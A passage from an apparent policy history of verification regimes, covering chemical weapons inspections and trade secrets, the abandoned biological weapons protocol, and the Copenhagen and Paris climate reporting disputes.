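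The Confidentiality Annex covers what happens to information after inspectors obtain it. According to the Conference on Disarmament, a working group was discussing confidentiality in industrial inspections by the late 1980s. The annex followed suggestions from the world chemical industry. It requires the organization to request only the minimum information it needs. Staff classify company data, store it securely and share it only with colleagues who need it. Where possible, they handle it in a form that does not identify the plant. They also sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave.

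Enforcing these promises could be difficult. The organization's Director-General can waive the immunity of an inspector accused of a serious breach, but this has little effect unless the inspector is in the custody of a government willing to prosecute. A special commission considers confidentiality disputes, but the organization itself is immune from lawsuits, and the treaty provides no compensation for a company that loses a secret. The best inspectors also tend to come from industry, and they may want to help former employers or please future ones. Governments can reject individual inspectors in advance, but a rejection takes effect only after 30 days, so a host cannot use it to delay a visit.

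Companies took some comfort from the IAEA, which had inspected civilian nuclear plants for decades without any government or plant operator lodging a complaint that it had leaked trade secrets. But nuclear inspectors tracked only a few radioactive materials, while chemical inspectors would have to deal with thousands of plants and a far more competitive industry. The CMA still saw "a reasonable likelihood" that the new organization could protect member companies' information.

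### Inspecting a plant with a secret process

Suppose a firm makes an ink additive from thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 chemical, and its success depends on a secret catalyst. The firm uses 200 metric tons of thiodiglycol a year, far above the threshold for inspection. Given 48 hours' notice of an inspection, its managers remove customer lists, turn off the screens in the control room and put a box over the device that feeds in the catalyst. They tape over the temperature and pressure gauges and plan a route for the inspectors that avoids unrelated laboratories.

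Without knowing which catalyst is in the box, the inspectors can still see the storage tanks, the reactors, the pipes between them, the waste treatment area and the loading bay. They can follow the thiodiglycol from delivery to finished product and check whether any pipe leads somewhere the firm has not declared. They can also compare the size of the equipment with the declared output, and look for ventilation or protective clothing that an ink plant would not need.

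Next they check the quantities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that purchase and stock records show the plant used 200 tons of thiodiglycol in a year, and the finished product contains 180. If the process has a yield of 90 percent, the numbers match. But if the yield is really 98 percent, the plant needed only about 184 tons, and about 16 are missing. The inspectors cannot distinguish an inefficient plant from an efficient one where thiodiglycol was stolen unless they learn something about the yield, which the firm considers a trade secret.

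The waste helps to show whether the firm has diverted any thiodiglycol. At a yield of 90 percent, about 20 tons should have ended up in waste or by-products, compared with less than 4 tons at 98 percent. The firm can let inspectors compare its waste records with its treatment tanks. It can also show selected batch records to one inspector and keep them in a locked container at the plant. The inspectors will then know roughly how efficient the process is, which is part of the firm's secret, but not how the firm achieves that efficiency.

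Finally, the inspectors ask for a sample from the production line. The firm's staff collect it, and an instrument at the site tests it for listed chemicals. A residue of mustard agent or one of its breakdown products would suggest undeclared production. If the test finds nothing, the inspectors learn nothing about the catalyst or the firm's other products. They also cannot rule out that the plant made a poison that is not on the list.

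### Whether the protections weakened the treaty

This last gap is the most serious consequence of protecting commercial secrets. The treaty bans any toxic chemical made as a weapon, including agents that nobody has invented yet, but a restricted test detects only known ones, so a government that developed a new agent could pass it. An unrestricted test would be more likely to find something unusual, but it would also reveal what else every honest company was making. Inspectors can partly make up for the gap with equipment checks, records and interviews, which do not depend on the list.

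Delay mainly protects governments. Twelve hours' notice and 108 hours of argument give a violator five days to clean up after a challenge. Defenders of the rules can reply that a production line is hard to dismantle in that time, that chemical traces may survive cleaning, and that monitoring the exits makes it risky to move weapons out. Their argument is more convincing for a factory than for a few shells or documents, which someone could destroy or hide inside the site. Even if inspectors find no weapons, they may find gaps and contradictions that strengthen a suspicion.

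The American constitutional exception is harder to defend. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that if an American court refused a search warrant on constitutional grounds and the owner kept inspectors out, the United States would not be violating the treaty. It expected negotiations over access to prevent this situation in nearly all cases. But a government that wanted to hide something could cite its own constitution, and outsiders could not easily tell whether the objection was sincere.

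Greco also saw a danger in the secrecy rules, because an organization that keeps everything confidential may protect companies well and still fail to convince other governments that nobody is cheating. By the early 1990s, critics of the IAEA worried less about leaks than about how little it told the public.

The main reply to these criticisms is that governments were unlikely to accept more inspection. The INF Treaty had no challenge inspections, and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe let states refuse them. The chemical treaty was the first worldwide arms agreement to let inspectors into so much of private industry. The United States, which had first proposed inspections "any time, any place", itself retreated from unlimited challenge inspections and helped to narrow the routine ones. Protecting companies' secrets weakened the treaty less, because an inspector rarely needs to know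 a plant's recipe to see that it is not making weapons.

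## 1993 to 2026: chemical inspections in practice and the failed inspection protocol for biological weapons

The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, but it could not join until two-thirds of the Senate approved. Opponents warned that foreign inspectors would steal companies' secrets and search private property without warrants. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, with conditions that met many of these objections. The thousands of inspections of chemical plants since then give some idea of how well founded the fears were. Meanwhile, negotiators tried to add inspections to the treaty banning biological weapons, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001.

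### The American ratification fight

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Senate Executive Report 104-33* recommended ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 1996. Supporters postponed the vote that month because they were unsure of winning it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003).

By the following spring, much of the argument was about business. The Republican Policy Committee's *Important Questions Remain* (1997) collected the opponents' claims and the supporters' replies. Opponents said that inspectors might come from countries such as China and France, which had active programs of industrial espionage against American firms. They also said that a foreign government might request a challenge inspection just to see inside a plant, and that the United States could not block the inspection alone. James Schlesinger, a former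 secretary of defense, told senators that the treaty would be "a godsend" to foreign intelligence agencies and the corporations they served.

Opponents also argued that challenge inspections threatened Americans' constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. When supporters replied that the treaty respected each country's constitution, opponents answered that Iranian courts could then limit inspections in Iran.

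The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which had helped write the inspection rules, supported ratification, as did a trade group of mostly small chemical companies and the main associations of drug and biotechnology firms. *Industry strongly supports CWC*, a White House fact sheet in the Federation of American Scientists' archive, estimated that the treaty would affect about 2,000 companies, not the 8,000 that critics claimed. Some 1,800 of them would only have to check a box showing roughly how much of certain organic chemicals they produced, without naming the chemicals. About 140 companies were likely to face routine inspections, and many of these belonged to the Chemical Manufacturers Association, so the companies that expected most of the inspections largely favored the treaty.

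They also had sales to protect, because the treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that don't join. The association said that about $600 million a year in American chemical trade was at risk. Opponents replied that the association's latest upper estimate for exports was only $227 million, or about 0.38 percent of the industry's total.

Donald Rumsfeld, another former defense secretary and the former head of a drug company, told senators that large firms would cope with the new rules much better than small ones. He said many small firms did not realize the treaty might apply to them. This was a fair warning about relying on trade associations, since a small firm with one valuable process could lose more from a leak than a large company with hundreds.

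The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions. Clinton (1997), in *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, promised to carry out the conditions. The treaty took effect five days after the vote, and the new Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague began to run the inspections.

### What the United States exempted

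The U.S. Senate (1997) set some of the American exceptions in its resolution of approval. The law that the U.S. Congress (1998) passed to carry out the treaty repeated these and added others:

| Subject | Treaty | American rule |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing an inspection | The host cannot refuse a challenge inspection | The president can refuse any inspection that he decides may threaten national security |
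| Samples | Inspectors can send them to approved laboratories abroad | No sample can leave the country for analysis |
| Entry without the owner's consent | The host must provide access, within the limits of its constitution | A routine inspection needs an administrative warrant, and a challenge inspection needs a criminal one |
| Plants covered | Large producers of most organic chemicals must report and accept inspection | By-products, waste streams and some organic chemicals are exempt |

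The president's right to refuse inspections was not among the Senate's 28 conditions. One condition required the president to seek an urgent challenge inspection of any country whose violations threatened American security. Congress therefore expected the United States to demand inspections of other countries while keeping the power to refuse them at home. The treaty has no exception for such refusals, so a president who used this right could put the country in violation.

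The warrant rules gave opponents most of what they wanted on searches. An owner can withhold consent "for any reason or no reason", and the government then needs a warrant. For a routine inspection the standard is low, and a judge must issue the warrant if the government shows that the plant has to report its activities and that the OPCW chose it by the treaty's procedures. A warrant for a challenge inspection requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law, and the government must give the judge the accusing country's evidence. An American judge could therefore refuse a warrant for an inspection that the OPCW might allow on a vague suspicion.

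Congress also protected confidential business information more than the treaty did, by letting companies seek compensation from the U.S. government for stolen secrets. Critics thought the standard of proof was low enough to invite unfounded claims. If an OPCW employee willfully leaks a secret and an American company loses money, the United States must withhold half its annual contribution to the organization unless the OPCW waives the employee's immunity or the company is satisfied. The law also bars offending inspectors, their spouses and their young children from entering the country.

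The law requires an FBI agent to accompany every inspection team but bars staff of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies. Companies evidently did not want a treaty inspection to turn into a visit from their domestic regulators.

Other countries noticed the exemptions, and in 2000 India's parliament passed a law that lets the government refuse inspection of a chemical weapons production facility if it would harm India's security or economic interests. The law covers fewer places than the American exception but adds an economic reason for refusing. Jonathan Tucker, a chemical weapons specialist, reported in *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Has It Enhanced U.S. Security?* (2001) that Russia was also taking steps to copy the American provisions. He thought the American right of refusal did harm even if no president ever used it, because the United States could hardly complain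 if Iran claimed the same right.

### Inspections since 1997

The United States declared its chemical plants three years late, so inspectors could not make routine visits to them until after May 2000. European plants had to accept most of the early inspections, and in 1999 the European governments refused to take any more until the United States complied. Iran was also late, and Tucker writes that it was happy to use the American delay as an excuse.

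Once inspections of American plants began, U.S. officials defined the boundaries of each site narrowly and restricted access so tightly that inspectors could not confirm the absence of banned chemicals. As in the treaty negotiations, the companies were more willing to compromise than the officials. The OPCW responded by inspecting the same sites repeatedly, which burdened the companies even though the officials had started the dispute.

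Other governments were also tightening the rules. By 2001, hosts could confiscate recording equipment if they claimed it still held data unrelated to the treaty. They could also copy everything in the inspectors' notebooks, laptops and cameras before the team left a plant. In Tucker's view, this violated the treaty's promise that inspection records would be inviolable. Copying does little to stop an inspector from leaving with a secret, but it shows the host what the inspectors found suspicious.

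The inspections continued despite these disputes and a shortage of money that threatened in 2001 to cut them from 140 a year to 25. The OPCW carried out its 3,000th industry inspection in August 2015, according to Diplomat Magazine (2015). It made 200 more in 2025, in 39 countries, as the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) records. Even at half that rate, the total would have passed 4,000 by the end of 2025. The 2025 inspections covered:

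- 11 facilities working with Schedule 1 chemicals, the warfare agents and their closest ingredients
- 49 Schedule 2 plants
- 10 Schedule 3 plants
- 130 plants making other organic chemicals

The organization planned 210 inspections for 2026, but the Director-General warned in March that travel costs, poor security and restrictions in several countries might prevent it from completing them.

No company is publicly known to have lost a trade secret to an OPCW inspector. In November 2003, the Congressional Research Service reported that there had been no prosecutions for unlawful disclosure. This was encouraging but not conclusive, since American plants had been open to routine inspection for only about three and a half years. A company might also not notice a theft or not want to publicize it. The law requires the president to report to Congress each year which companies claim to have lost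 secrets, but part of that report is classified.

Still, Schlesinger predicted large-scale espionage, and if he had been right, thousands of inspections should have produced at least a few public complaints. The record is much closer to the marginal increase in risk that the Office of Technology Assessment expected. It does not show that inspections would have been safe without the protections, because inspectors always worked under them.

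Hackers may now be a greater danger than dishonest inspectors, because a hacker inside the OPCW's computers might reach the files on many plants, not just those an inspector visits. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the OPCW blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails and one advanced malware campaign. The Director-General said that a successful attack of this kind could expose confidential information.

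### Why governments do not use challenge inspections

No government requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first four years, and none is known to have done so since, although American opponents of the treaty had worried that foreign governments would abuse these inspections. In August 2003 the United States accused China, Iran, Russia and Sudan of activities inconsistent with the treaty, but it did not ask the OPCW to inspect any of them.

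One reason is that an accuser may have to reveal how it knows where to look. Tucker suggested that Washington was protecting its intelligence on Iran, or feared that Iran would demand an inspection in the United States in return. The president had a right to refuse such an inspection, but other governments considered that right a breach of the treaty.

American diplomats gave a different reason at a conference in 2003. They said that challenge inspections would be unlikely to find hidden weapons and could falsely clear a guilty country. With invented numbers, suppose a government is 80 percent sure that another is cheating, and an inspection would catch a cheat 30 percent of the time. If the inspectors find nothing, the probability of cheating should fall only to

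(0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2) = 74 percent

The accuser would learn little, but the accused could announce that inspectors had cleared it. The objection is reasonable, though odd coming from the government that first proposed challenge inspections. It also does not account for deterrence, since even a 30 percent chance of exposure might discourage some governments from cheating.

By 2001, China, Cuba, India, Iran, Pakistan and Russia were trying to make challenge inspections harder to request by arguing that a state must first exhaust every form of consultation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states should try to clarify a concern first whenever possible, but they don't have to exhaust every form of consultation. Tucker predicted that the longer governments went without requesting a challenge inspection, the more hostile a request would seem and the more proof others would demand.

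Accusing a country with a powerful protector is even riskier. The protector cannot block an inspection on its own, but it can retaliate in trade or other negotiations and veto punishment in the UN Security Council. An accuser might therefore damage an important relationship and still see the violator go unpunished.

Syria under Bashar al-Assad had this kind of support from Russia, which in 2017 vetoed an extension of the international inquiry into who was using chemical weapons there. Western governments repeatedly accused Syria but relied on special OPCW missions instead of requesting a challenge inspection. Russia's support may not have been the reason, since these missions already gave the OPCW some access. But the missions could not make Assad's government tell the truth. By March 2026, the OPCW had resolved only 7 of the 26 issues it had raised about Syria's declarations since 2014,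 and more than 100 sites might have been involved in the weapons program.

Inspectors made faster progress after Assad fell in December 2024. They visited 20 sites in the year from March 2025, and the new authorities handed over more than 50,000 pages of documents. But even a cooperative host could lose evidence. In August 2025, experts from the old program told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Poor security delayed the visit until late January, five months later, and by then the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said the cylinders had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard, and promised to investigate. Critics of the treaty's rules on challenge inspections had worried that evidence could disappear during a delay of only five days.

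The OPCW cannot start a challenge inspection unless a member government requests one. After allegations that combatants in Sudan's civil war had used chemical weapons, the Director-General said that he had no authority to act on his own initiative and had received no sufficiently substantiated request.

### The biological weapons protocol

Governments banned biological weapons in 1972 without creating any means of inspection. The Soviet Union secretly ran a large program in violation of the ban, as Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. In 1995 negotiators in Geneva began work on a protocol that would add declarations and inspections to the ban. The Clinton administration was working with other governments to draw on the chemical treaty's methods, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

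The chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, produced a full draft in March 2001. It required governments to declare their biological defense programs, their highest-security laboratories and certain other facilities, including some vaccine plants. An international organization would have checked these declarations by visiting sites it chose at random. It would have given two weeks' notice and sent a small team, and the host would have decided how much to show them. A government that suspected a violation could have asked for a more intrusive investigation. Investigating a facility would have required the approval of a majority of the organization's governing council, whereas a challenge inspection under the chemical treaty goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's council votes to stop it.

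American drug makers opposed the random visits. Their trade association, PhRMA, would accept investigations only where there was evidence of a violation. Yet PhRMA had supported the chemical weapons treaty, whose routine inspections need no such evidence.

Drug makers had less to fear from chemical inspections, because these concentrate on plants that handle large amounts of particular chemicals, than from biological inspections, which would have come much closer to their most valuable work. A competitor with a sample of a chemical product usually cannot work out how to make it cheaply. But a specially engineered microbe may contain the most valuable part of the process, and a competitor could grow more of it from a sample. Companies also worried that the mere news of a biological weapons inspection could frighten customers and investors.

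The methods that let a chemical firm hide its recipe would also have worked less well at biological sites. Comparing what enters a plant with what leaves it does not work for living organisms. Under ideal conditions, a bacterium that divides every half hour will have about 17 million descendants after 12 hours, so a missing thimbleful could matter as much as a missing ton. A vaccine maker can also clean the tank in which it grows microbes and use it for something else. Inspectors would have had to rely more on records, interviews and analysis of the microbes themselves, which were what companies most wanted to protect.

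Drug makers could also cite a bad experience. In 1994, Russian inspectors visited two sites belonging to the American drug company Pfizer, under a separate arrangement between Russia, the United States and Britain. Pfizer had no weapons program and little to gain from the visits.

During the 1990s Britain, Canada, the Netherlands, Brazil and other countries held trial inspections at vaccine plants, drug factories and laboratories. They generally concluded that managed access let inspectors learn something useful while companies protected their secrets. But the owners were cooperative and had no violations to hide, so the trials were a better test of protecting secrets than of catching a violator.

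On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. He said it would not improve the ability to verify compliance, would do little to deter a country that wanted biological weapons, and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. American officials also feared it would weaken export controls on equipment and microbes.

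The first of these reasons was serious, because a government that made weapons in an undeclared laboratory had little to fear from random visits to declared ones. But supporters of the draft wanted the visits to make it harder to hide a weapons program inside a declared facility and to give governments a basis for asking further questions. They did not expect the visits alone to catch cheats. The American objections also conflicted with each other, since more intrusive visits would have been more likely to find violations but would have exposed more secrets.

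Military secrets probably mattered as much as commercial ones. Six weeks after Mahley's speech, The New York Times reported that the United States had secretly researched biological defense. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercially available equipment. American officials considered this work legal because its purpose was defensive. Foreign inspectors might have disagreed, and declaring the work would have prompted them to ask about it.

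The negotiations worked by consensus, so they could not continue without the United States. In December 2001 it proposed ending the negotiators' mandate. Delegates at the conference that followed were angry, and it had to adjourn for a year. Governments then settled for annual meetings where experts exchanged information. In December 2022 they set up a working group to consider verification again, along with other ways of strengthening the ban. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the ban with an AI verification system, but he gave few details. As of late 2026 the treaty still has no inspectors.

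### Whether secrecy brings disclosure

The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020) that international organizations learn more when they can keep secrets. A government may have intelligence about another country's violation but fear that publishing it would reveal a spy or a satellite's abilities. A company may have figures that would help settle a trade dispute but not want its competitors to see them. Both have a reason to share such information with an organization that can use it without passing it on. Carnegie and Carson support this partly with the history of the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, which began using more intelligence from its member governments in the 1990s.

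The chemical industry's behavior fits this argument fairly well. Its trade associations suggested secrecy rules for the treaty, endorsed the result and then lobbied for ratification. But the rules only partly explain the industry's support, because the American association had supported a ban long before negotiators wrote them. And once the treaty was in force, companies had to submit reports and accept inspections whether or not they trusted the OPCW.

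The evidence on intelligence sharing is less favorable. The U.S. Senate barred American agencies from giving the OPCW any intelligence until procedures were in place to protect it. Before each release, the agencies had to remove anything that could betray a source and approve the release "no matter how thoroughly it has been sanitized". The head of the CIA could waive these rules only case by case. In 2003 it was still unclear how much intelligence governments were sharing with the OPCW, and the Congressional Research Service thought that fear of leaks might be holding them back. Better secrecy might have persuaded them to share more, as Carnegie and Carson would predict. But the OPCW already had some of the most detailed secrecy rules of any international organization, and no challenge inspection took place under them.

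The biological protocol would also have had rules to protect confidential information, many modeled on those of the chemical treaty, but they did not satisfy PhRMA or the American government. This does not refute Carnegie and Carson, whose argument is mainly about governments and companies that want to share information but fear leaks. PhRMA's members did not want to share it. They expected little benefit from random visits, so even a small risk to their secrets was a reason to refuse.

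## 2007 to 2026: China's objection at Copenhagen and the climate reporting that followed

Under a 1992 treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, almost every government has to report its greenhouse gas emissions. Diplomats use the term measurement, reporting and verification (MRV) for counting emissions, reporting them and checking the result. At the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009, the United States demanded international verification of China's actions to limit its emissions. China refused, and the dispute nearly wrecked the conference.

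China's refusal is harder to explain than refusals over missiles and poison gas. Emissions figures reveal little that would help an enemy, and in Coe and Vaynman's model of arms agreements, a deal is always possible when monitoring has no military use. The Americans also said they had no plans to inspect Chinese factories.

### How governments count emissions

No instrument measures a whole country's emissions. Statisticians calculate most of them with a simple formula:

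emissions = activity data × emission factor

Activity data are quantities such as tons of coal burned or hectares of rice planted. The emission factor is the amount of gas released per unit of activity. For coal, it depends on how much carbon the coal contains and how much of that carbon burns. Each ton of burned carbon becomes 44/12 tons of carbon dioxide, because a carbon dioxide molecule weighs 44 atomic mass units and its carbon atom weighs 12.

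Suppose, with invented numbers, that a power station burns 1 million tons of coal that is 50 percent carbon, and that 98 percent of the carbon burns. It emits

1,000,000 × 0.50 × 0.98 × 44/12 = about 1.8 million tons of carbon dioxide

If the coal is really 60 percent carbon, the figure rises to almost 2.2 million tons, so an honest count of the coal can still produce a wrong total.

A reviewer can test the activity data by adding a country's coal production and imports, then subtracting exports and coal put into storage. The result should roughly match what power stations, factories and households report burning. If it does not, the reviewer might ask for provincial statistics, fuel deliveries to individual plants or laboratory tests of coal. Some of this information is commercially confidential because a competitor could estimate a steelmaker's costs from its fuel use. But governments do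 not always keep such data secret. Ramesh (2009), India's environment minister, told parliament in *'There Has Been A Shift'* that India already published the carbon dioxide emissions of every power plant.

Ramesh also gave an example of outsiders getting an emission factor badly wrong. In 1990 an American report estimated that India's flooded rice fields emitted 38 million tons of methane a year. Indian scientists then measured the gas in the fields and estimated 2 to 6 million tons, and other countries came to accept 4 million. The example shows why a developing country might distrust foreign reviewers, but also that it could correct them with better measurements.

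### Unequal duties and the Bali phrase

The 1992 treaty put the heavier duties on rich countries, which had caused most of the warming. They had to file a yearly inventory of their emissions, which international experts reviewed. Developing countries only had to send occasional general reports, called national communications. According to Rajamani (2010), an Indian legal scholar, the treaty's rules provided for the "review" of inventories, but governments only had to "consider" national communications. By the time of the Copenhagen conference, China had become the world's largest emitter but had filed only one such report, in 2004, with emissions figures for 1994.

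In 2007, at a conference in Bali, governments agreed to negotiate a new deal covering both rich and developing countries. Rich countries would take on "measurable, reportable and verifiable" commitments or actions. The clause on developing countries called for "nationally appropriate mitigation actions", meaning steps to limit emissions that suited each country. It said that technology, money and training would support these actions, and it ended with the phrase "in a measurable, reportable and verifiable manner". That phrase could apply to the actions, to the foreign support for them, or to both. India argued that it covered only actions with foreign support. Most governments thought it covered all the actions as well as the support, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Status of the Copenhagen Climate Change Negotiations* (2009).

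The quarrel over grammar reflected a larger disagreement about the duties of rich and poor countries. Most developing countries saw the separate clauses as a "firewall" between the two sets of duties, while the United States saw them as a bridge. The US proposal for Copenhagen would have required every country except the poorest to report each year. Independent experts would have reviewed the reports, and other governments would have questioned each country about them in public. The United States offered money to countries that could not afford this.

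### From the American demand to the last day

Shortly before the conference, China announced that by 2020 it would cut its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output by 40 to 45 percent from the 2005 level. To check whether it had done so, an outsider would need reliable figures for both China's emissions and its economic output.

On 8 December, the second day of the Copenhagen conference, The Guardian published a leaked Danish draft agreement that proposed international verification of developing countries' actions. The Chinese negotiator Su Wei objected to this proposal, according to Lin and Buhi (2010) in *The Copenhagen Accord and the Silent Incorporation of the Polluter Pays Principle*. The next day, several developed countries supported international verification, while many developing countries replied that each country should verify its own actions (Akanle, Appleton and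 colleagues, 2009).

That week China offered to subject its reductions to rigorous internal accounting but not to outside scrutiny, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Enforcement of nations’ reduction promises is an obstacle at climate talks*. The American envoy, Todd Stern, replied that developing countries already accepted scrutiny from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Trade Organization (WTO). On 16 December China, India, Brazil and South Africa, negotiating as the BASIC group, said they would collectively cut emissions by 2.1 billion tons by 2020, but voluntarily and without outside verification.

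On 17 December, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton said the United States would help raise $100 billion a year by 2020 for poorer countries, but only as part of a deal that included transparency from China and other large developing countries. She said a refusal even to commit to pursuing transparency would be "kind of a deal breaker". The offer made it harder for China to refuse, because poorer countries could now blame it if they lost the money. The same day, China's vice foreign minister, He Yafei, said China could consider dialogue "that is not intrusive, that does not infringe upon China's sovereignty", according to Reuters' *China welcomes 100 billion U.S. climate fund but says talks remain critical*.

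On 18 December Premier Wen Jiabao promised the conference that China would improve its domestic monitoring, become more transparent and take part in international dialogue. President Obama told the same audience that without accountability an agreement would be "empty words on a page". The two then met for 55 minutes. An American official said in the White House's *Press Gaggle by a Senior Administration Official* (2009) that Wen's side was saying the right things about transparency, but Obama wanted more than an agreement to agree. One draft of the accord still had a gap in the paragraph on developing countries' reports, with a note that the United States and China would supply the wording.

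Wen sent a lower-ranking official to a later meeting of leaders. Obama then began planning with European and smaller developing countries to go ahead without the BASIC group if necessary. The American official thought this helped persuade the four countries to try again. They also wanted to avoid blame for a failed conference.

### The bargaining over words

At about seven that evening, Obama walked into a room where the four BASIC leaders were meeting. American officials said he had an appointment there with Wen and learned only on his way that the others were there too. Beijing Review (2010), a Chinese state magazine, also reported that the two had planned to meet, but said his arrival surprised everyone inside.

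Ramesh did much of the arguing for the four countries. He described the negotiation to parliament four days later and again in 2014, in The Hindu's *Hard Choices at Copenhagen*. By his account, the two sides went through the following words:

| Wording | What happened |
|---|---|
| Review, scrutiny or verification | The United States wanted one of these. The BASIC countries resisted for almost 36 hours. |
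| Dialogue or discussion | The BASIC countries offered these, and the United States refused. |
| Assessment | The Americans insisted on it, and the BASIC countries refused. |
| International consultations | Obama called it a pointless talking shop, then accepted it when Ramesh said the IMF and WTO used the term. |
| Technical analysis | Obama thought "technical" would narrow the analysis, and the BASIC countries dropped the word. |
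| International consultations and analysis | Both sides accepted it, along with a promise to respect national sovereignty. |

India and China had agreed beforehand to reject any text without the promise on sovereignty. Although the compromise included that promise, China's chief climate official, Xie Zhenhua, banged the table and shouted when he heard the terms. Wen told the interpreter not to translate.

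The *Copenhagen Accord* (2009) said that developing countries would verify their own actions and report the results every two years. It also provided for international consultations and analysis under "clearly defined guidelines that will ensure that national ...", but nobody had written the guidelines yet. The precedents were also more intrusive than Ramesh suggested. IMF economists, for example, visit a country, question its officials and publish their own judgment of its policies.

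The Accord set stricter rules for actions paid for from abroad. A developing country that wanted foreign money for a project would list it in a registry, and the project would be open to international measurement, reporting and verification. This followed India's reading of the Bali phrase. Donors also had a reason to inspect these projects, since they would want to know what their money had paid for.

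China did not object to all foreign verification of emissions at its plants. It already accepted such checks under the Clean Development Mechanism, which let rich countries pay for emission cuts in poorer ones and count them toward their own targets. Independent auditors, many from European firms, had to check each project before it earned any credits. China had earned almost half of all the credits, worth more than $1 billion, according to Lee in *China Fears Climate Change Openness*.

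But China did object when the mechanism's board rejected some of its wind farms. The board suspected that China had lowered its wind power subsidies to make the projects appear to need foreign money. Chinese delegates called this a "wild guess" and said each country had the right to set its own energy policy. They had accepted auditors who measured what a wind farm produced, but not a board that questioned the government's reasons for setting its prices.

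### Who blamed whom

Decisions at the conference required consensus, and Venezuela, Bolivia, Cuba and Nicaragua opposed the Accord, partly because a small group had written it in private. Governments therefore did not adopt the Accord and agreed only to "take note" of it, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009).

European officials were the harshest critics of China. Ed Miliband, the British climate secretary, accused it of trying to "hijack" the conference, though he was also complaining about China's opposition to global emissions targets. Sweden's environment minister, Andreas Carlgren, speaking for the European Union, blamed the United States and China equally. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that Miliband was trying to escape his country's obligations and divide the developing countries. Beijing Review credited Wen with rescuing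 the talks.

In *The President's News Conference in Copenhagen, Denmark*, Obama (2009) presented the wording as a success. He compared the process to the WTO's examination of its members and said it would reveal much of what the United States needed to know. He also said satellites could monitor a lot of what countries did.

In India, opposition parties accused Ramesh of giving too much away. He admitted that he had agreed to consultations and analysis after promising parliament that he would accept only an exchange of information. But he said that the American demand was "really directed on China" and that nobody had questioned India's figures. India had resisted alongside China partly out of solidarity and partly because the rules would apply to both.

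In January 2010 China and India sent lists of planned actions to the UN, as called for in the Accord, but did not mention the Accord itself. Stern complained the next month that their statements showed "a desire to limit the impact of the accord", according to The Washington Times (2010).

### Why China objected

Chinese officials usually cited sovereignty, but it was hard to see how oversight would threaten it. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, told Dialogue Earth that oversight would not involve factory inspections. Senator John Kerry said much the same and thought each country could check itself if it shared its methods and results. Dialogue Earth's article, *Sino-American Entanglement/Misunderstanding over MRV*, found that neither side had clearly defined the oversight they were arguing about. China may have feared something more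 intrusive than the Americans intended, but such a misunderstanding should have been easy to clear up in the two weeks at Copenhagen.

Fairness was a stronger argument. China had offered its target voluntarily, while rich countries had promised emission cuts and aid under earlier agreements, and most governments thought those promises had not been fully kept. The United States had never joined the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets for rich countries. To China, the United States seemed to be asking to audit another country's voluntary effort after avoiding its own obligations. But this explains China's resentment better than its refusal, because the proposed reviews would also have covered rich countries.

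*When China said "no"*, by the journalist Cao, emphasized the fear of binding limits. European governments wanted the world to halve its emissions from the 1990 level by 2050. A Chinese delegate, Lü Xuedu, calculated that this would leave 10.5 billion tons a year for the whole world. China had emitted 6 billion in 2005 and might need all of that if it kept growing at the same rate. A system for verifying a voluntary target could later be used to enforce a compulsory one. The Congressional Research Service likewise thought that developing countries resisted verification because it would tie them more closely to a system for enforcing compliance.

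Trade penalties were a related worry. Climate bills in the US Congress included charges on imports from countries that did too little about their emissions, and verified figures might help Congress justify the charges. Doniger replied that openness would protect China because the bills exempted countries that were doing all they could. This protection depended on American officials agreeing that China was doing enough.

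Lee, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, thought China was embarrassed by its statistics. He argued that local officials falsified economic figures and ignored orders, and that foreign experts would discover how little control Beijing had over those officials. He offered no direct evidence that Wen had this concern, but later corrections to China's coal figures showed that the statistics were weak.

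Fear of binding limits best explains China's behavior as a whole. China accepted auditors on projects that brought in money but resisted verification of a national target. It later accepted expert reviews under the Paris Agreement, which lets each country set its own target and doesn't punish countries for missing it. Embarrassment over weak statistics wouldn't explain that later acceptance, because the statistics would have been just as embarrassing under the Paris Agreement.

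### From Cancún to Paris

In December 2010 governments meeting in Cancún, Mexico, turned the Copenhagen compromise into a formal decision. International consultations and analysis would be "non-intrusive, non-punitive and respectful of national sovereignty", close to what He Yafei had offered a year earlier. Technical experts would study a developing country's report and discuss it with the government, and other governments would then ask questions in a workshop. The decision ruled out discussion of whether the country's policies were appropriate. Projects with foreign support remained open to international verification.

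The 2015 Paris Agreement replaced the separate systems for rich and poor with a single one. Under Article 13, every country has to report its emissions and its progress toward its own target, and experts review the reports. Developing countries can claim flexibility on some requirements if they lack the capacity to meet them. The article repeats the words "non-intrusive" and "non-punitive" and the promise on sovereignty, which now protect rich countries too. The detailed rules, which governments agreed in Poland in 2018, work as follows:

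1. The government files a report every two years. It can combine figures to protect confidential business and military information.
2. The UN climate secretariat chooses a team from a list of experts whom governments have nominated. Nobody on the team can be a citizen of the country under review.
3. The team checks whether the inventory follows the agreed methods, leaves out any sources or contains inconsistencies. It sends the government questions and can ask for more information.
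4. In some reviews the team visits the country and meets the officials who compiled the figures. A developing country that claims flexibility can choose a review from abroad instead.
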